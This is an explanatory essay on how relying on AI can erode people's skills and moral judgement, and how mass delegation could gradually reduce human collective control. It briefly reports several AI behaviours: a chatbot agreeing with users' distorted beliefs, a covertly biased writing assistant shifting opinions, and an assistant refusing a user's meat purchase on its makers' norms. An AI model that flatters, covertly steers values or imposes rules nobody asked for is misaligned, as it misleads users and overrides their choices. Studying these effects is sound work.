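People who let software settle hard questions for years may get better answers and still become worse at finding them alone. In an invented example, an accountant spots 80 of every 100 errors in a company's books on her own, and 90 with software that highlights suspicious entries. Two years later she still spots 90 with the software, but only 70 when it is down. Her clients are better off on nearly every day, but her own skill has declined, and nobody will notice if they only measure her work with the software on.

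People who rely on machines can lose a skill, fail to acquire one, or lose the habit of deciding for themselves. A taxi driver who once knew every street in her city may forget them after ten years of satnav. Her son, who has used satnav since his first driving lesson, may never learn them. Her brother still knows the streets, but he follows the satnav into a traffic jam he would have avoided if he had stopped to think. Practice would probably bring back the driver's knowledge, but her son needs teaching, and her brother only needs a reason to think before he turns.

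### Doctors with the software switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, on days when the software was off, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648).

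Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as often happens after an unusually good spell. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

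The detection rate with the software on gives another reason for doubt. Pooled trials suggest that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so if the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate should have been around 36%, but it was 25.3%. Either the doctors had become much less thorough even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would also explain part of the drop when the software was off.

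Even if the whole drop is real, lack of practice probably didn't cause it, since the doctors were still examining hundreds of patients without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused when it was off. That sounds more like the taxi driver's brother than the taxi driver, and the effect might fade quickly if the software were taken away.

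A longer study found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed a hospital in Yokohama for three years after it put the software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined using the software with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving even without the software, and the others stayed about the same.

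This study was also observational, and it covered only one hospital. Still, its results make it doubtful that detection software generally erodes experienced doctors' skills within a few years. It excluded examinations by novices, so it can't show what happens to doctors who train with the software from the start.

### Pilots flying by hand

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator, removing the automation in stages. The pilots could still control the plane well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. The researchers thought pilots might keep these mental skills better if they followed the flight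 closely while the autopilot was on.

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann found in *Flying the Needles* (2016) that manual flying skills also fade without practice. They had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted the pilots' precision better than total experience did, and long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots.

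When pilots handle a plane badly after the autopilot disconnects, they may lack a skill they were never taught. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls kept pulling the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, though people often cite the crash as a case of pilots forgetting how to fly.

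### Learning with the answers at hand

The evidence of harm is strongest for people who are still learning, partly because researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help while they practised maths. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those with only their books and notes. In a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it.

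Another group used a version that gave hints, written with the help of teachers, instead of the answer. They did 127% better on the practice problems and about as well as the book group in the exam. So the hints prevented the harm, but doing better in practice didn't leave these students any better at maths than the book group.

Adults show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group wasn't clearly faster either. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

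An AI tutor can also beat good teaching. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with a carefully designed AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The tests came straight after the lessons, though, so they didn't measure how much the students remembered a year later.

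Danaher describes an older experiment that did check what people remembered. Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues had people solve a logic puzzle, some with software that showed which moves were allowed. Those with the prompts were faster at first, but those without them ended up making fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months later.

### Asking a chatbot what to do

Coding quizzes don't show whether people still make their own decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that they don't in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a Claude model rate each conversation on whether it could give the user false beliefs and how far the user was handing over moral judgements or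 personal decisions.

About 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, for example because Claude agreed that the government was spying on them. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or decisions were rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health had at least one of these problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development, the most common use.

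Some users asked a chatbot for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic partner, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and came back for the next one as soon as they had a reply. A few later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values. They found no case in which someone had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, but a person who had done so might never notice, let alone tell the chatbot.

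People rated the conversations with moderate or severe problems more favourably than average. The share of rated conversations with such problems also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

The study shows people handing over decisions, but it can't show whether their judgement is getting weaker because it covers single conversations rather than following people over time. A man who has a chatbot write his messages may have always asked his sister for help before. The ratings are also rough. The model's ratings were usually within one level of a human rater's, but the scale had only four levels.

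Sharma and colleagues don't think that deferring to a machine or losing a skill is bad in itself. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't lost any power over their life. They think losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. Moral judgement is probably the clearest example of such a skill.

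### Does moral judgement need practice?

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) argues that moral skill can fade just as manual skill can. A carpenter learns to work with different kinds of wood by handling them often and seeing what goes wrong. Similarly, people learn when to be patient, when to be blunt and how to tell a frightened person from a hostile one by dealing with others and seeing what happens. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, develops from these skills. If machines take over the situations in which people learn them, fewer people will develop that wisdom.

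Automated weapons are one of Vallor's examples. Soldiers can learn restraint by having to decide whether to hold fire, and they have much less chance to learn it if they watch a machine decide. Vallor thinks technology could also help people build moral skill, but she doubts that the market will push it that way. Green applies her idea to AI and also thinks people will lose moral skill unless they make an effort to keep it.

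Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman develop the argument in *AI and Phronesis* (2022); phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. They worry less about dramatic choices than about everyday ones, such as whether to trust someone with a loan. Aristotle thought people become good at judging by judging often, so if software takes over the small decisions, people will be out of practice when they face large ones. For example, a manager learns a good deal about her staff over ten years of deciding whose excuse for missing a shift to believe. If software makes those decisions instead, she may choose badly when she has to decide whom to make redundant.

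It is plausible that relying on machines weakens moral judgement, but there is hardly any direct evidence, because nobody seems to have measured people's moral judgement before and after years of delegation. People also get plenty of practice from other situations. A manager who delegates some decisions to a machine still has to deal with her children, her neighbours and a colleague who drinks too much.

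Practice also improves a skill only if people find out when they were wrong. A carpenter sees the joint split, but a judge rarely learns whether a sentence was too harsh, and after thirty years she may only have become more sure of herself. If so, taking away some of her practice would do less harm than Vallor's comparison suggests, and telling her what became of the people she sentenced might help her more than keeping that practice would. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting individual character.

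### Skill and values within one field

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) offers a way to describe these losses as losses of autonomy within a single field, such as reading scans or approving loans. Autonomy in a field requires competence, meaning the ability to make informed judgements in that field, and values in that field that are authentically one's own. A radiologist could lose autonomy in reading scans and keep it everywhere else.

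Using a machine well includes knowing when to doubt it. A cracked shovel feels wrong in the hand, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled an MRI scan. An AI system's wrong answers usually look like its right ones, so users have to judge each answer by how reliable the system is in general. If they also lose confidence in their own judgement, they become less likely to reject the system's answer when they should.

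People's values can drift without their noticing. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, described by Buijsman and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a writing assistant secretly biased towards one answer. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that answer. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't.

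Buijsman and colleagues think a change of values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it and judge whether it fits who they are. That is a reasonable minimum requirement, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone failed to meet it. The participants didn't notice the bias, though most could probably have seen it if someone had pointed it out. People also pick up opinions from friends and newspapers without noticing.

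### Plato and the calculator

People have long worried that relying on tools weakens the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will make people forgetful, because they will trust marks on a page instead of their own memory, and that they will seem wise without being wise. He was probably right about memory, since few people can now recite a long poem, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that ability back.

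Danaher doesn't think the example of writing refutes today's critics. Writing looks worthwhile because people know how it turned out, and nobody knows that yet about AI. AI may also change how people think in different ways than writing did. Calculators are a closer comparison, because they do the calculation instead of recording it, and most people get by well with poor mental arithmetic. Buijsman and colleagues reply that calculators are far more reliable than AI and that their serious failures are easier to spot. Schools also still teach children arithmetic first.

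Danaher argues mainly against the writer Nicholas Carr, who claims that automation wears away people's capacity for deep thought. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead took the opposite view, comparing thinking to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for the decisive moment. Danaher accepts that people will get worse at the tasks they hand over. To prove that this is bad in general, Carr would have to show that the loss spreads to other abilities, or that it destroys something so valuable that life is much worse without it.

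Danaher would avoid AI help when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to spread and the practical benefit is small. If a task matters only for its results, losing the skill is a problem only when the machine breaks down or is unavailable. How much effort to put into keeping the skill then depends on how likely that is and how bad it would be.

This is a sensible way to think about personal tasks such as household budgets. But people who are supposed to check the machine may need the skill every day, even if the machine never breaks down, because without that skill they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

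### When losing a skill matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine fails 100 times a year, and a person in good practice takes over each time and handles 10% of the failures badly. That makes 10 bad outcomes a year. A better machine fails only 10 times a year, but the person is now so out of practice that she handles half the failures badly, which makes 5. There are half as many bad outcomes even though she is five times worse at taking over. If she still handled half the failures badly, the better machine would lead to more bad outcomes only if it failed more than 20 times a year.

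So a reliable enough machine can make up for a good deal of lost skill, as long as someone notices when it fails. But the harm from each failure matters too. If the better machine failed only on the hardest cases, and its failures were therefore three times as serious as the old one's, its 5 bad outcomes would do more harm than the old machine's 10.

The same reasoning works for colonoscopy. If software raises the detection rate by 8.1 points when it is on and lowers doctors' own rate by 6 points when it is off, a hospital's overall rate rises as long as it uses the software for more than about 43% of patients. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate the gain, because they compared the software with doctors who had already come to rely on it. In Poland, detection with the software on was lower than it had been before doctors started using it. That difference could be due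 to chance, but if it was real and the software caused it, using the software for more patients wouldn't have brought detection back to its earlier level.

Map reading, surgery and moral judgement come out very differently:

| | How often the machine fails or is missing | What an unaided failure costs | Whether people need the skill to judge the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map reading** | Rarely in a city, more often in the hills | Usually a late arrival, occasionally a life | A little, to notice an absurd route |
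| **Surgery** | Rarely, if hospitals use it only for routine work | Possibly the patient's life, within minutes | Yes, to see that something is going wrong |
| **Moral judgement** | Nobody can say, because people disagree about the right answers | Anything from a hurt feeling to a ruined life | Almost entirely |

Using GPS probably weakens people's sense of direction. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found in 2020 that drivers who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested only 13 of the drivers three years later, a very small sample, and the heavier users had declined more. Even if the effect is real, most drivers lose little by it, though a mountain rescuer should keep practising with a map and compass.

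Surgery is more like flying. Today's surgical robots mostly copy the movements of a surgeon's hands. If a robot could do the routine parts of an operation by itself, the surgeon would still have to take over when an artery tore, with no time to look up how. The greater danger may be to the next generation of surgeons. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane found that surgeons using robots needed much less help from their trainees, so many trainees mostly watched and finished their training with little skill.

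People may never notice when a machine gives them bad moral advice. A driver knows when she has arrived at the wrong house, but Helen has no such signal if an adviser persuades her to neglect her father. She could recognise the mistake only by using her own moral judgement, which she has stopped doing. Moral judgement is therefore the most important of the three skills to keep, even though the evidence that people are losing it is the weakest.

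### Keeping the skills that matter

One of the four remedies Buijsman and colleagues propose is for the system to warn its users when it is likely to be wrong. For example, American doctors use software called NarxCare to flag patients who may be addicted to opioids, but it also counts painkillers that people buy for their pets. If the software noted that a vet had written the prescription, the doctor would know to ignore the alarm.

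They would also give people work of their own instead of having them correct a machine that is doing the same job. In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and an AI system read the same scans separately, in place of the usual two radiologists. Together they found slightly more cancers, and the radiologist still read every scan. Where people and AI have to work on the same task, as programmers often do, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI, though they admit that nobody has yet tested whether this works for AI in particular.

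Two proposals for protecting people's values are to add some friction, such as a pause that makes users think about what they want, and to have the system adapt to each user's values. These proposals work against each other, because a system that adapts to a user will give that user fewer reasons to stop and think.

Practising without the software may also harm other people. Suppose a hospital switched its software off one day in five to keep its doctors sharp. If the software really raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, about 16 more patients in every 1,000 would go home with an undetected adenoma that the software would have led the doctor to find. Pilots avoid this problem by practising in simulators, and doctors could practise on recorded examinations. Helen can practise even more easily by writing down what she thinks she should do, and why, before she asks the software.

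## What happens to human control when most people delegate?

Suppose a hundred farmers in a valley each decide every spring what to plant. A new program chooses crops better than they do, and one by one they start to follow it. Ten years later, the program in effect decides what the whole valley grows. Nobody chose that, because each farmer handed over only the decisions about her own fields. If one farmer goes back to deciding for herself, the other ninety-nine still follow the program.

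In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) say that someone delegates only if she acts on an AI system's answer in a decision that matters, without much checking, comparing or thinking of her own. A farmer who asks an AI system about soil types hasn't delegated, but she may have if she plants whatever it recommends. They admit that nobody knows how common delegation is, because most studies record what people intend to do or say they do, rather than what they do.

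### Falling behind the neighbours

Suppose a farmer who relies on her own judgement picks the wrong crop one year in ten and loses the harvest. Her neighbours let a program choose their crops and lose the harvest one year in twenty, so on average she harvests about 5% less than they do. She can live with that until land comes up for rent and they outbid her. Eventually, people who follow the program farm most of the valley, even if nobody who distrusted it changed their mind.

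In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect similar pressure on companies and governments. A company that keeps people in charge of its investments and suppliers may lose business to rivals whose software decides faster, and a country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind militarily. Sharma and colleagues think people will first lose out to other people working with AI assistants, before they compete directly with machines working alone.

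Companies are adopting AI quickly. Among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August, according to census figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). But companies that use AI don't necessarily let it make decisions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues also searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any mention of AI risks. Almost none mentioned the race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, or the concentration of power among those who control it, although experts had ranked both among the most severe risks. Managers may worry about these risks without saying so publicly, but outsiders have little sign that they do.

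Some institutions don't face this kind of competition. A village council that spends three evenings arguing over its budget won't be replaced by a neighbouring council that lets software do it in a minute.

### Nobody left to ask

A farmer who lets a program plan her crops may get worse at planning, but she can still ask an older neighbour for help. If most farmers in a valley delegate, the valley could eventually have no one left who can plan a season without the program. If 4% of the farmers with this skill retire each year and nobody learns to replace them, half will be gone in 17 years.

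The decline can start before the machine works well. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, they stop paying to develop it in humans, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A nineteen-year-old won't spend three years at agricultural college learning a job she expects software to do for free. The valley then needs the software more, partly because everyone expected that it would.

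Along with the skill, the farmers lose support such as the merchant who stocked unusual seeds and the adviser who visited farms. Any one farmer could probably stop using the program, but all hundred couldn't stop in the same spring, even though each keeps the legal right to.

### Wrong together

On average, the program clearly helps, because five farmers a year go wrong instead of ten. But its mistakes all come at once:

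| | A hundred farmers deciding independently | A hundred farmers following one program |
|---|---|---|
| **Average number wrong each year** | 10 | 5 |
| **Chance that more than 20 are wrong** | Less than 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| **Chance that all 100 are wrong** | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 20 |

If a failed harvest hurts only the farmer who planted it, the program is still the better choice. But if the valley has a famine whenever more than 20 farms fail, farmers who decide independently would cause one less than once in a thousand years, while farmers who follow the program would cause one about every 20 years.

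Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. If ten farmers in a hundred plant the wrong crop, they can see from their neighbours' fields what they should have planted, but if all hundred plant it on the same advice, they have no better harvest to compare theirs with and may blame the weather.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than each member's own method. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think advice from AI could create a similar monoculture, depending on how many companies supply it, how much their systems differ, and how often people act on it.

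The table makes the farmers look better than they would in practice, because real people don't decide independently. They copy their neighbours, read the same newspapers and remember the same bad winter. In the 1840s much of Ireland's rural population depended on a single variety of potato, and blight ruined it across the country. A program adds to the risk of widespread failure only if it makes people's decisions more alike than custom and fashion already do.

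### Values that come with the advice

Advice about crops depends on the goal of the farming. A program set to prioritize this year's yield will recommend crops that need a lot of water, and growing them will run down the groundwater. One farmer with the same priority uses a little too much water, but many farmers following the program can empty the aquifer.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that users don't choose these values. They come from a system's training and from companies' design decisions, and people who treat its answers as neutral information can adopt those values without noticing. Power also passes to whoever can change the program. A seed company that wanted the valley to plant its wheat once had to persuade a hundred farmers, but if it owns the program, it only has to change a setting.

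The program's next version will also learn from records of what the valley planted, which by then will reflect the program's own advice. Developers can't solve this problem by keeping machine-written text out of their training data, because the farmers' own behaviour will have changed. Nobody will have recent records of what they would have planted without the program's advice.

### Are people's choices converging?

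*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared the real choices of 1,000 American social-media users with the choices AI agents made for them. The agents favoured more popular options, so people's choices became less distinctive. Agents that knew the user's tastes did this less, but also narrowed each person's range of interests.

Conversations with AI can also bring people's choices closer together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 1,500 people, 10,000 interactions with AI and 30 kinds of decision. On average, people who started with opposite inclinations ended up making more similar choices, even though the chatbot leaned towards whatever each person already favoured.

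*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) has less clear results. People discussed dilemmas with language models and wrote advice about the dilemmas. Their advice resembled the models' messages, and the conversations temporarily shifted their values towards a more personal focus. But advice from people who had used the same company's model didn't become detectably more alike.

So AI can make people's choices more similar, but it doesn't always. We also can't tell from these experiments whether the effect lasts for years or spreads through a population. Convergence isn't always bad, since people also become more alike when they all move towards the right answer. It is more worrying when they converge on whatever is popular, as the agents' users did.

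### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures could eventually cause humanity to lose control over its own future. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and the systems need people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

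The second reason is that a government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a stake in their prosperity. Governments funded by oil exports have less of a stake and tend to listen to their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state to behave similarly if it is funded by taxes on AI profits and has machines to staff its offices and police its streets.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that fixing one problem can make another worse. Suppose machines do most of the work, and the government shares out the profits so that everyone can live. People then depend on a government that no longer needs them. In the worst case, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford food. Companies and governments would bring this about by following their ordinary incentives, even if no machine sought power. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

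An essay on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, disputes that everyone would lose power. If machines earn no wages, all the income goes to their owners, who are people. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The likely result is a small, extremely powerful elite, unless the machines work against the people they are supposed to serve, which is a more familiar danger.

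That seems a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it doesn't help the farmers much. If three shareholders in another country control what the valley's farmers plant, the people who live there aren't in control, even though other humans are.

The same essay argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. This is true of problems that stay reversible, but if the valley waits 17 years to see what happens, it will have half as many people who can farm without the program.

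In *gradual disempowerment*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter can't construct a believable story in which shareholders, politicians and voters all lose out, and asks for one. The commenter also asks why a politician wouldn't win by promising to prevent this. Another argument is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would ask where things were heading and change course. One reply is that people often prefer not to disrupt things or question their beliefs, and an adviser that respects those preferences won't make them wiser.

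Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes things worse but leaves out people fighting back, which would slow them down. For example, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to go different ways because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

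The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, while the screenwriters won limits on AI, partly because the studios still needed them to write. A strike works only as long as employers need the strikers, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument fairly well.

### Dependence is nothing new

The farmers didn't control the valley before the program arrived either. Grain prices depended on harvests in other countries, a ministry decided which pesticides were legal, and few farmers could have explained how a weather forecast works. No single person decides how much bread reaches a large city each morning, and people rarely feel oppressed by that. Someone who objects to the program has to explain why it is worse than the markets, experts and officials people already rely on.

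Relying on a human expert may differ from relying on an AI system because the expert is easier to hold to account. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that doctors and lawyers have professional duties and that clients can question them, whereas an AI system may give an answer that nobody can trace or be held responsible for. But the law can make companies liable for what their systems do, as Britain has done for self-driving cars.

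Delegation can also give people access to expertise they never had. The farmer with the best land could always afford an agronomist, and the program now gives similar advice to the poorest farmer in the valley. If she used to plant whatever her landlord suggested, she may now have more control over her farm, and the valley may grow a wider range of crops. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can widen access to expertise, but they warn that poor people may have to use it in place of professionals while rich people use both.

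Many users see AI as giving them more control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 51 daily chatbot users, found that these perceived gains shaped how they used chatbots. But people can each feel more capable while their society as a whole loses the ability to change course.

The best reply to the pessimists is that democratic control has never meant voting on every decision. Voters elect a legislature, which makes rules on matters such as aircraft safety and medicine doses and appoints people to enforce them. Delegation could make this kind of control easier. An official who wanted to protect the groundwater once had to watch a hundred farmers, and now she only has to check one program. A legislature with authority over the seed company could also use the setting that lets the company change every field at once.

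### Keeping collective control

A society that wants to be able to take decisions back from machines has to practise doing so. For example, ten of the hundred farmers could take a turn each year at planning without the program. If they still chose as well as they used to, the valley would have one extra failed harvest every two years. If they were so out of practice that they failed three years in ten, there would be five extra failures every two years, but people would at least find out how much skill the farmers had lost. They could also compare those ten farms with the other ninety.

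Everyone would have to take part, because a farmer who skipped her turns would gain an advantage over the others. Countries face the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more burdensome a safeguard is, the more people will try to get around it. Countries that give up some of AI's benefits to keep human control may also fall behind those that don't, they warn. They think such limits would need international cooperation and would mostly buy time.

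Having more than one provider helps less than it seems to. Suppose half the farmers use a second program that is also wrong one year in twenty, independently of the first. All hundred farmers are wrong only once in 400 years. But in nearly one year in ten, just one program is wrong and fifty farms fail, which is more than enough for a famine, so famines happen about twice as often as with one program. With ten independent programs and ten farmers using each, famine happens about once in 87 years. If every farmer instead consults the same three independent programs and follows the majority, it happens once in 138 years.

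There is some evidence that people can use several advisers well. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw the advice of three AI systems usually became more accurate, whether or not the systems agreed. But when five systems were almost evenly split, the disagreement seemed to leave people uncertain and make their decisions worse.

All these figures assume that the programs make different mistakes, but programs from different companies may make the same ones. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the choices of language models and human readers on a task with no right answer, and found that the models agreed with each other but not with the readers. It also cites earlier work in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. A regulator who wants independent advice should therefore test how often the systems fail on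 the same cases, as well as count the companies. Farmers also need to be able to move their records to a rival program, or they will stay with their first one however many others there are.

Finally, the public needs authority over what the machines are for. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a personal assistant that won't let its user buy meat because of norms its makers built in. It discusses whether such an assistant can coerce anyone, and whether citizens rather than experts should choose its norms. The assistant is only annoying if the user can easily switch to another, but if every shop takes orders through assistants with the same rule, that rule is close to a law, even though no legislature passed it.

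In the valley, an elected water board could set a limit on groundwater use and require the program's maker to build it in. The farmers could argue about the limit in public and vote out the board if they thought the limit was wrong. But the board would also need to know whether the limit was working. Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians will increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. If the board asks the program how much water is left, the program's maker can influence both the limit and the evidence for changing it, so the board should have its own staff measure the wells.
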